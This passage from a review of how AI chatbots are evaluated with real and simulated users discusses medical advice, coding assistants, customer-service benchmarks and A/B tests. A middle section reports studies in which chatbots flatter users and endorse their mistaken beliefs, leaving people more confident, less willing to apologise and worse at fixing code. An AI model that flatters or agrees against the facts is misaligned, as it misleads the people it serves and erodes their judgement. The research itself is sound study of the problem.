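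In the study, 1,298 adults in the UK each played the patient in one or two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually that of the National Health Service. All participants chose one of the five responses and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers counted the answer about conditions as correct if any of the named conditions was on the doctors' list.

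For the model-alone test, the researchers gave each model the full text of the scenarios and the same two questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition came up in the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
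| Model alone chose the right response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right response | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high, so its success rate was at most about 48%. The four groups were about equally good at choosing a response, and overall they were right 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

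Some of what the models knew never came up in the conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and in seven of those 16 the user added symptoms later. One participant acting out gallstones did not mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models also made mistakes of their own. Two users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only one of the two had said that the headache came on suddenly, which would matter to a doctor, but a doctor would also have asked.

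On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations with the chatbots, but users included one in at most half as many final answers. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users wrote down, 38.7% were correct, so users chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had been worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing a response. Users of the other two models did not differ significantly from the control group in their willingness to recommend them.

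Bean and colleagues also compared the users' results with the models' scores on 236 medical licensing exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. Such exams are the usual test of a model's medical knowledge. In 56 of 60 comparisons, the model scored higher on the exam questions than its users did on the matching scenario, and the two sets of scores were largely unrelated. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while under 20% of its users answered the scenario correctly. The evidence that the scores are unrelated is weaker than the evidence that the models scored higher, because some scenarios had too few matching questions (six for tinnitus) to give a precise score.

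### Objections to the medical study

The scoring may exaggerate the models' advantage in naming conditions. One match was enough and wrong guesses were not penalized, so longer lists were more likely to score. Users listed only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models listed more when they answered alone, part of the gap of about 60 percentage points reflects longer lists. Choosing a response, which matters more to a patient than naming the illness, does not have this problem. On that task the models averaged 56.3%, only about 12 points above users, and the gap was not statistically significant for Llama 3.

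The model-alone test was also easier because the model received a clear account written by doctors, whereas users had to decide which parts of it to pass on. Making that choice is a real part of seeking advice, which is a reason to test with people, but it also means the model-alone scores were not a realistic target. A fairer comparison might be with a doctor who has to interview the patient.

The participants were not ill. Real patients can say where it hurts without checking a text, and have a stronger reason to read the answer carefully. But they may also be frightened, and they have no written summary of the relevant facts, so it is unclear whether they would do better or worse. The scenarios also covered common conditions, which people can often recognise without help, so a chatbot might help more in rare cases.

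The most serious limitation is the age of the models. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether people using them would too. No replication with human users and 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The closest newer work tested models without users. Ramaswamy and colleagues had reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the test resembled an exam because the model had to answer with one of four letters and could not ask questions. They gave 17 scenarios to five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in the exam format and as messages a patient might write. This comparison can show how much the question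 format matters, but not whether patients would write those messages or follow the advice.

### Exam questions answered with a chatbot

In the medical study, the exam questions and the users' tasks were different problems. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used the same 396 multiple-choice questions for both. The questions cover mathematics, physics and moral reasoning and come from MMLU, a widely used test of language models. Lee and colleagues had tried this earlier with 30 questions.

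Chang and colleagues recruited 650 online workers for the main study. Each worker answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In one condition, people used the chatbot from the start. In the other, they first answered the question themselves. They received $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

The model-alone test had two formats. In the letter-only format, which many leaderboards use, the model had to reply with only A, B, C or D. In the free-text format, it could answer as it liked, and another model extracted its choice. In one question, the model had to identify which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 does not become 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. In the free-text format it could round each number in turn and find that 559 becomes 600, but in the letter-only format it had to produce "D" immediately.

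The letter-only scores differed from the users' accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, and the free-text scores by 10. This is probably because chatbot users normally receive free text, so a letter-only test doesn't reflect the answers they see. Developers can switch to testing with free-text answers without recruiting participants.

Even the free-text score overstated the difference between the two models. GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B when the models worked alone, but the gap was 9 points for people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points for those who answered on their own first. A company deciding whether the larger model is worth its price could come to a different conclusion depending on which figure it used.

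The gap shrank because users affected the two models differently. With GPT-4o, they were less accurate than the model alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. With Llama 3.1 8B, they were less accurate on 39% and more accurate on 44%, partly because they noticed some of the weaker model's mistakes.

On individual questions, the model's free-text accuracy correlated only loosely with its users' accuracy (about 0.45). Some scatter is unavoidable when only a few people answer each question, but Chang and colleagues calculated that the correlation would be between 0.88 and 0.94 if users were as accurate as the model on each question. The model's accuracy correlated even more weakly with how much people improved with its help (about 0.26).

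To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o classify the conversations. Only 34% followed the pattern that a model-alone test assumes, in which the user enters the question almost word for word, the model answers, and the user submits that answer. Many people asked a related question instead, often leaving out a fact needed to solve the problem. In the rounding example, someone might ask only which numbers round to 500, and then have to apply the answer to the four options.

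Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which a user got a question wrong that the model always answered correctly alone. In the more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o, the model gave the right answer in 36%, a wrong one in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%. So in most of these failures, the user never received a correct answer to accept or reject. In the medical study, more of the failures happened after the user had received one. The tasks probably explain this difference, since an exam question has one answer, while a chatbot asked about a headache offers several possibilities and leaves the user to choose.

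The two studies also differ on whether chatbots helped. In *ChatBench*, people who answered first and then used the chatbot corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. The medical study's control group could search the internet, whereas people in *ChatBench* had only their own knowledge without the chatbot, so the chatbot there would look more useful.

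*ChatBench* has some of the same weaknesses as the medical study. Its two models date from 2024, and participants answered questions they had not chosen. Newer models answer most MMLU questions correctly, so repeating the study with them would require harder questions to tell them apart.

A model can also score higher on tests without improving noticeably for users. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied four techniques meant to improve models' ability to infer what people believe and want. The techniques raised scores on the usual multiple-choice tests about stories but produced no reliable gain in conversations about mathematics or code, where another model played the user. The researchers also had 100 people discuss problems such as a job crisis with versions of a model that differed in the technique applied,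 then rank the replies. The improvements were often too small for people to notice.

### Programmers with an assistant

Benchmark scores may still show roughly which model will help people more. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, tested this with 243 programmers, most of them students. Each had 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as possible. Some had no assistant, and the others had either a chat window or autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types. The assistants were not given the task description unless the programmer typed it in.

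The assistants used three families of models that differed clearly on coding benchmarks. CodeLlama-7b scored lowest, CodeLlama-34b scored in the middle and GPT-3.5 scored highest. The researchers later added a GPT-4o group, but did not randomly assign people to it along with the others. All of these models are now obsolete, so the study is of interest for the relationship between the measures.

| | CodeLlama-7b | CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 |
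|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task, compared with no assistant (400 s) | 10 s longer | 64 s shorter | 78 s shorter |
| Autocomplete suggestions accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Chat replies from which people copied code | 29% | 27% | 35% |
| Average rating for helpfulness (out of 10) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5.1 |

Users worked faster with models that had higher benchmark scores, but their gains in speed were not proportional to the gains in score. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than that of CodeLlama-7b, and its users finished tasks 22.8% faster. The chat version of GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Users of GPT-4o were not significantly faster than users of GPT-3.5.

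No assistant significantly increased the number of tasks people completed. Mozannar and colleagues think the session was too short, which is plausible because the average participant completed only 3.6 tasks. The time savings were also uncertain, and only the saving with GPT-3.5 was significant compared with having no assistant.

The assistants' effect also varied by type of task. They cut the time for data-handling tasks by 26.3% and for editing existing code by 17.1%, but people took 11.4% longer on algorithmic problems with them. The algorithmic problems came from HumanEval, so the assistants seem to have helped least with the kind of problem developers were using to compare them. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive. They chose the 17 tasks so that no model could solve all of them.

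People accepted the fewest suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and rated it the least helpful, yet they worked faster with it than with CodeLlama-7b. Two problems may explain the low ratings. Many people complained that its autocomplete suggestions ignored the surrounding code, and its chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as those of the other two models. These problems did not cancel out the benefit of better code.

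The only evidence for this mismatch is that preferences put two of the three models in the wrong order, since GPT-3.5 came first on every measure in the table. Accepting a suggestion is also a quick reaction to a line or two of code, unlike a vote between two full answers on a site such as Arena. Mozannar and colleagues found a better signal in their logs by checking whether accepted code was still there up to a minute later. Code from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 remained more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, which agrees with the time measurements.

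### An assistant that improved both results and ratings

Ratings and results can also improve together. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIMXAI*, worked on systems that explain a machine learning program's predictions in conversation. An older system, TalkToModel, interprets questions with a fixed grammar and answers with templates. The researchers replaced only this conversational part with a language model, keeping the program and explanation methods the same. Thirty people without special training then used both versions to answer multiple-choice questions about a program trained on diabetes data.

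| | TalkToModel | SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Average number of chat turns | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Average chat time | 7.4 min | 5.8 min |
| Rating for clear communication (out of 5) | 3.33 | 4.60 |
| Rating for helping to reach the goal (out of 5) | 3.10 | 4.37 |
| Rating for response speed (out of 5) | 4.37 | 4.03 |

Overall, 80% of participants preferred SimXAI. Only its speed received a lower rating, and that difference was not significant.

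The improvement was large, and the older system's failures were easy to see. TalkToModel sometimes failed to identify what "it" referred to in a follow-up question, and the other older systems the researchers examined sometimes gave no answer. People know that something has gone wrong when they have to rephrase a question, or when they ask a shop for a refund and don't get one.

The study provides less evidence about scores for the text itself. Nguyen and colleagues found that 93.6% of SimXAI's replies in one test set and 91.5% in another stated the underlying explanations accurately. They reported no such scores for TalkToModel, but they rate its accuracy in this respect as high, and its templates copy the explanations directly. An evaluator who scored only this quality might therefore have found no advantage for SimXAI, although its users answered many more questions correctly.

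### Answers that flatter the user

Failures are harder to notice when a chatbot agrees with its users' mistakes. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them.

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, had 24 students who were new to machine learning fix two faulty programs, each with four planted errors. Each student used a different chatbot for each program. One endorsed the student's misconceptions and the other corrected them, but the two were designed to behave alike when the student had none. A separate language model, which had the solutions, identified the misconceptions and passed the same information to both chatbots.

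Each student used both chatbots. They did significantly worse with the agreeable one than with the corrective one, and corrected fewer of their misconceptions. They relied on unhelpful advice in nearly half of their interactions with the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% with the corrective one. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. The sample was small, and the corrective chatbot was probably better than most real assistants because it had a hidden answer key.

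In more personal matters, people rated the flattering answers higher. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot.

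Participants who received flattering replies became more convinced that they were right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and by 25% in the live conversations. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. An earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), which covers two of the experiments, reports that participants rated the flattering replies 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

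The results on disputes are weaker evidence of worse judgement than the programming experiment, because a quarrel has no established correct answer. In the imagined disputes, the standard was the opinion of Reddit users. In the real ones, no independent person decided who was at fault, so the experiment showed that flattery changed people's minds, but not that it made them less accurate.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared scores from testing the model alone, ratings and results for four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One version had no special instructions. The others were told to put accuracy before agreement, to be gently supportive, or to agree with almost everything. The researchers asked each version factual questions and then repeatedly challenged its answers. In one user study, 200 people discussed topics such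 as the four-day working week with the chatbot. In another, 198 people wrote emails and revised them using its feedback.

| | Accuracy first | No special instructions | Gently supportive | Strongly agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on general knowledge, no challenge | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Satisfaction in discussions, compared with the accuracy-first version (five-point scale) | – | 0.64 higher | 0.47 higher | 0.52 higher |
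| Average gain in email quality after feedback (five-point scale) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

People were least satisfied with the version that was best at holding on to correct answers, and they found it less respectful than the other three. But the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions, so neither the model-alone test nor the ratings predicted it. The emails were simple and a model judge scored their quality, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

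The ratings and the accuracy scores also came from different tasks. People rated discussions of opinion, which had no correct answers. Naveed and Fain acknowledge this, and add that their instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as how often it agreed. People may have disliked the tone in which the accuracy-first version disagreed with them, in which case a warmer version could be equally accurate and more popular.

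Asking people to choose between chatbots gives some evidence of what their ratings reflect. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said its advice was objective.

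The largest flattery experiment suggests the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting share prices and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one instructed to flatter more.

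The ordinary chatbot flattered participants and offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. But people who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The extra flattery reduced the convergence, but people still ended up no further apart than those without a chatbot.

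Much of the apparent conflict comes from the experiments' different comparison groups. Bo and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a more candid one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no chatbot at all. Flattering advice can be worse than candid advice and still better than none, because it contains some useful information. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people learn to discount the flattery they are used to. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than others.

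Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In Naveed and Fain's study, the two agreeable versions were no more popular than the one without special instructions, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time. Together, these results suggest that users prefer about as much flattery as ordinary chatbots already provide. Developers who select new versions by user ratings might therefore not keep increasing flattery, but they would have little reason to reduce it.

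## Simulated users

Every experiment in the previous section needed paid participants, and newer models had often replaced the tested ones by the time the results appeared. Simulated users avoid much of the cost and delay. A simulated user is a program, now usually a language model, that plays the person's part in a test conversation, so developers can rerun the same test on each new version of a system.

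τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, shows how this works. An agent here is a language model that can look up and change records as well as talk. Each of the 165 tasks starts with written instructions for the simulated user, which describe a customer's goal, such as returning an order or changing a flight. Some other tests add a persona, which might specify the customer's age or patience. The agent never sees these instructions. It has a database and the company's policies, and must find out what the customer wants by talking.

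The simulator and the agent then take turns, each responding to the conversation so far. In most such tests, the conversation ends when the simulator signals that it has finished or the conversation reaches a turn limit. In τ-bench, a program then compares the final database with the one correct result and checks whether the agent's replies contained the information the customer needed (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, *Lost in Simulation*, 2026). The agent passes only if both are correct.

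Testing with simulated users falls between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation. It measures whether the system can complete a task over a whole conversation, which scores for single replies cannot show. But no real person misreads the system's answers or is affected by the outcome, so the result is only a proxy for what people would achieve. It is useful only if the simulator behaves like people in the ways that affect success.

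### Single turns and whole conversations

Simulated users predate large language models. *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) tested 16 systems with a simulator whose decisions followed hand-written rules. In each conversation, the simulator had a goal that listed constraints, such as a Japanese restaurant in the city centre, and information to request, such as its phone number. A conversation succeeded only if the system met every constraint and supplied everything requested within 20 turns.

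The researchers also had the usual component scores, calculated one turn at a time, but these did not always predict success in whole conversations. In both comparisons below, the parts of the system not being compared stayed the same.

| Component | Score on single turns | Success with simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the user's wishes: TRADE | 48.6% of turns fully correct | 22.4% |
| Tracking the user's wishes: SUMBT | 46.7% of turns fully correct | 27.8% |
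| Wording replies: a neural network | BLEU of 51.6 | 43.0% |
| Wording replies: sentences copied from old conversations | BLEU of 33.1 | 80.9% |

One reason is that a single-turn test gives the component a correct history, while in a real conversation it has to work with its own earlier mistakes. In one example, a system missed the price range the user had asked for, and the conversation got stuck with the simulator repeatedly requesting a postcode. The large gap between the two ways of wording replies may also exist because the simulator understood the copied sentences unusually well, since its language understanding came from the same collection of conversations.

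Takanobu and colleagues then had 100 crowd workers talk to each of five systems.

| System | Success with simulated users | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 (separate components, mostly rules) | 80.9% | 62% |
| System 16 (one network for the whole task) | 48.5% | 23% |
| System 11 (one network chooses and words replies) | 47.7% | 23% |
| System 13 (as System 11, with SUMBT) | 40.4% | 14% |
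| System 6 (SUMBT, with rules and copied sentences) | 27.8% | 27% |

The simulator exaggerated the success of four of the five systems. The true gap may be wider, because the workers judged their own success, and the callers in the restaurant experiment overestimated theirs. Takanobu and colleagues reported correlations of 0.46 to 0.72 between simulated and human results, and concluded that simulation was a valid substitute for people early in development. Their results support this for large differences, since System 1 was clearly best on both measures, but give less support for smaller ones. System 6 came last with simulated users and second with people, although its lead over the next two systems could be due to chance.

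### Simulated patients and exam takers

A language model can produce much more natural messages than hand-written rules can, but the results may still be unrealistic. Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday words, keep messages short and not invent symptoms. It consulted one of the three chatbots and then answered the same two questions as the human participants. They ran ten conversations for each combination of scenario and chatbot, 300 in all.

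| | Chatbots alone | Simulated participants | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right response | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |

Simulated participants chose the right response about as often as the chatbots did alone. They did better than real people, possibly because telling a model to have no medical knowledge does not remove that knowledge.

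The simulated participants also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right response or none did. All ten were the same model with the same instructions, so their conversations were more like ten attempts by one person than a sample of ten people. Running more of them would have made the average more precise but no more representative.

The simulation also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find hard. Bean and colleagues fitted a line predicting real participants' accuracy in each scenario from simulated accuracy. A faithful simulator would have given slopes near 1. For choosing a response, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, so even with the steepest slope, a rise in simulated accuracy from 0% to 100% predicted a rise of only 33 points in real accuracy. For naming conditions, the slopes were zero or slightly negative. These estimates are imprecise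 because there were only ten scenarios per chatbot.

Chang and colleagues tried to make a simulator more realistic by training it on people's conversations from their exam-question experiment. Their simulator, also GPT-4o, receives a question and writes an opening message to the chatbot. After each reply, it either submits an answer or writes another message. The researchers trained it on the conversations about 237 questions, including the answers people finally chose, and tested it on 159 others. They compared its accuracy on each question with that of real users.

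| Method of predicting users' accuracy | Correlation (GPT-4o as chatbot) | Average error | Correlation (Llama 3.1 8B as chatbot) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, free-text answers | 0.49 | 20 points | 0.61 | 20 points |
| Simulator before training | 0.41 | 19 points | 0.39 | 23 points |
| Simulator after training | 0.63 | 15 points | 0.65 | 17 points |

Training raised the correlation between the simulator's predictions and people's results by 22 points with one chatbot and 26 with the other. Before training, the simulator did not reproduce people's mistakes, so it got far more questions right every time than real users did. Its predictions also correlated less well with people's results than those of a much simpler test without any user. Adding an unrealistic user to a test can therefore make the test less informative.

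Even after training, the simulator explained only about 40% of the variation in users' accuracy between questions. It beat the model-alone test clearly for GPT-4o but only slightly for Llama 3.1 8B (0.65 against 0.61). The test questions were new, but the chatbots, subjects and kind of participant were the same as in training. The simulator has not been tested on predicting how well people do with a new chatbot, which is what a developer wants to know.

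### Simulated customers

Agent benchmarks depend on simulated users more than most tests do, yet *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) still described direct comparisons with human users as scarce. Two studies in 2026 made such comparisons on τ-bench by having people play the customers while keeping the agent and the scoring the same.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on all 165 tasks. Three separate groups of people each did every task, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another. For each habit, such as using polite words, they compared its rates among simulated and real users with the Dice coefficient. Belz and Gatt used the same coefficient for descriptions, but here the smaller of the two rates replaces the shared attributes and the scale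 runs from 0 to 100. If simulated users are polite twice as often as people, the similarity is 100 × 2 × 1 / (2 + 1), or about 67. Zhou and colleagues averaged these similarities within four areas of behaviour. They then combined the four averages, a score for how closely success rates matched and a score for how closely ratings of the agent matched into an index from 0 to 100. The table shows three of the areas and the average gap in success rates across five levels of task difficulty.

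| Who played the customer | Communication style | Sharing of information | Reaction to errors | Gap in success rates | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 93.5 | 8.1 points | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 87.6 | 11.9 points | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 88.1 | 17.2 points | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 72.4 | 9.6 points | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 70.9 | 74.8 | 12.5 points | 69.5 |
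| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 80.0 | 14.0 points | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested. The simulators were too cooperative and too similar to one another. They tended to give all their details at the start, while people gave theirs more gradually. They rarely showed real uncertainty, and when the agent made a mistake they changed course without objecting. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that makes agents look more successful than they are with people.

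But the index averages different things. GPT-4o's style was very unlike people's, yet its success rates were only 9.6 points from theirs, not much more than the 8.1-point gap between groups of people. A developer who only needs success rates might prefer it to DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-5.1, a newer and stronger model, had the largest gap in success rates in the table. Zhou and colleagues found that generally more capable models were reliably better simulators only within the GPT series.

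UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, had a lower index than Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of similar size. Chang and colleagues' training may have worked better because their examples came from the same task as the test.

Zhou and colleagues also had the simulators fill in the questionnaire that people answered after each conversation. GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's human-likeness by 55% of the scale and its overall quality by 18%. The simulators' answers only predict what users might report about their experience. The benchmark's pass-or-fail score was largely unrelated to people's ratings, so even a simulator that predicted task success perfectly would not measure user experience.

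Seshadri and colleagues tested how much an agent's measured success depends on the choice of simulator and on who the real customers are. They first changed only the model that played the customer, keeping GPT-4o as the agent. On the 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so two companies using different simulators could report scores almost nine points apart for the same agent.

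They then ran every retail task five times with simulated users and chose 18 for people to do, three at each success rate from 0% to 100%. The agent's average success rate with simulated users on these tasks was therefore 50%, close to the 45.2% it achieved with American participants. The rates differed more on individual tasks. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants on the tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and with only 39.0% on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

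Some of the first gap comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time still has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some of the tasks it always failed were probably just hard. This cannot easily explain the second gap, since both easier and harder tasks can produce a 60% result by chance.

The simulator also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the difference in success between the two groups was nearly 19 points, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were that old.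 Differences between participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were smaller and not statistically significant. A developer who saw only the simulated score would not have known that the agent served one group worse.

Participants in both studies were acting out instructions, so even a simulator that matched them perfectly might not behave like customers with their own money at stake. Each study also compared simulators with people on only one agent, so the results show how far simulators misjudge an agent's success, but not whether they would pick the better of two agents.

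### Simulated conversations without a task to complete

Evaluators also use simulated users to study chatbots' effects on people, where there is no correct final state to check, such as whether a chatbot encourages users to think for themselves. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (October 2026) tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. The benchmark has 809 criteria from 26 sources, each describing a desirable or harmful behaviour.

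Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user in conversations of up to six turns. It receives a persona, a reason for seeking help, and a hidden aim of provoking a failure. The scenario also sets what the user should try at certain turns, but not the wording, so every model faces the same pressure at the same point. For example, a learner might ask the chatbot to choose between a design course and a programming course, then mention at the third turn that enrolment is about to close. When the researchers repeated conversations, the runs differed in whether they covered the scenario's objectives 18.9% of the time without these planned moves and 6.1% of the time with them.

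A model judge then decides whether the behaviour occurred. The tested models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of conversations that tested for one, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of conversations that tested for one. They did worst on criteria about learning. In one conversation with a student under deadline pressure, Claude Sonnet 5, this time as the chatbot, asked for the student's ideas and then wrote the whole essay.

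The scores are closer to intrinsic evaluation than those of τ-bench, because a judge assesses the chatbot's replies and there is no task result to check. The majority verdict of outside experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of reviewed cases. This supports the labels, but it does not show that they predict what happens to users, such as whether students learn more from a chatbot that passes the learning criteria. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call the criteria proxies for human impact and leave their relationship to users' outcomes to future research.

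The failure rates also do not estimate how often these behaviours occur in ordinary use. Ten of the project's own experts rated the simulated user's pressure as significant or extreme in 70.9% of sampled conversations, whereas the simulated customers on τ-bench are easy to deal with. The experts found the behaviour somewhat or very realistic in 81.4% of conversations, but realistic behaviour is not necessarily typical, and nobody compared these users with real ones in the same situations.

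### Checking a simulator against people

Comparing simulated users with real ones is a stronger check than rating their realism. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses 150 sessions from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant and has simulators take over from the real user partway through. Each simulator gets a short profile of that user, including age group, education and feedback habits. The benchmark compares the simulator's messages and reactions with what the user did next.

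Hong and colleagues found that simulators that sound like real users don't necessarily behave like them. Showing the simulator examples of real users' messages made its own messages closer in meaning to the real ones for 11 of 12 models, but improved the prediction of explicit feedback, such as likes and dislikes, for only three of the ten models with complete results. The simulators' reports of their own state could also be unreliable. In one set-up, Hunyuan-3 rated four aspects of its experience after every turn, and in 82% of sessions none of the ratings changed. They conclude that evaluators should test simulators against real behaviour before using them to compare assistants.

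More realistic simulated users can also change an assistant's evaluation results. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for agents, Naous and colleagues trained user models on real conversations with assistants and found that assistants performed substantially worse with these simulated users.

How accurate a simulator must be depends on how its scores will be used. To estimate how often an agent will succeed, an evaluator needs to compare the simulator's results, task by task, with those of people doing the same tasks with the same agent. Averages are not enough, because an agent can have the same average success rate with simulated and real users while succeeding on different tasks. The people should resemble the intended customers, and the evaluator should report results for each customer group. At least two separate groups of people should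 do the tasks, as in Zhou and colleagues' study, since a simulator cannot reasonably be expected to match people more closely than two groups of people match each other.

To choose between systems, the evaluator also needs results from human users for several of them. A simulator that adds ten points to every system's success rate would still rank the systems correctly, but one that adds 25 points to some and none to others would not. Takanobu and colleagues' simulator was close to the second case. The evaluator also needs to repeat the check when the systems change a lot, because a simulator that matched people using last year's chatbot may miss the new one's mistakes.

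A simulated conversation is not, on its own, evidence about outcomes that develop later. For example, a simulated student's test score does not show what a real student would remember a month afterwards. To draw conclusions about a later outcome, the evaluator has to show in a study with people that the behaviour being scored is associated with it.

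## Field trials and records of real use

Unlike laboratory participants and simulated users, people who use a system for their own purposes suffer the consequences of its mistakes. Researchers can study them through field trials that randomly assign them to different systems, or through records that a running service already collects, such as ratings, conversation lengths and return visits.

### A/B tests

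Companies usually run field trials as A/B tests. They give a randomly chosen share of users the new version and the rest the current one, over the same days, and compare the groups. The groups initially differ only by chance, so a difference too large to be chance comes from the new version. Trials in schools and clinics use the same reasoning, though researchers there often assign a whole class, or all of one clinician's patients, to the same version.

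*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes such tests on a chatbot already in use and defines two measures of success:

- Engagement breadth: the share of periods (such as days) in which a user was active, averaged over everyone in the group.
- Engagement depth: the total amount of use, averaged over only those users who were active at all.

For each measure, the company reports the "lift":

Lift = 100 × (test group's average / control group's average − 1)

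Engagement depth, the average number of messages per active user, can mislead. Suppose each group has 100 users and the test lasts one day. In the control group, 50 people send ten messages each. In the test group, 50 people do the same, and another ten try the chatbot and send two each. Breadth, the share of users who are active, rises from 50% to 60%, a lift of 20%. Depth falls from 10 messages to 8.7, a lift of −13%, although nobody used the chatbot less. Random assignment makes the two groups of 100 comparable, but not their active users, because the new version influenced who became active. Averaging over everyone in the group avoids this problem and gives 5.0 and 5.2 messages, a lift of 4%. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis.

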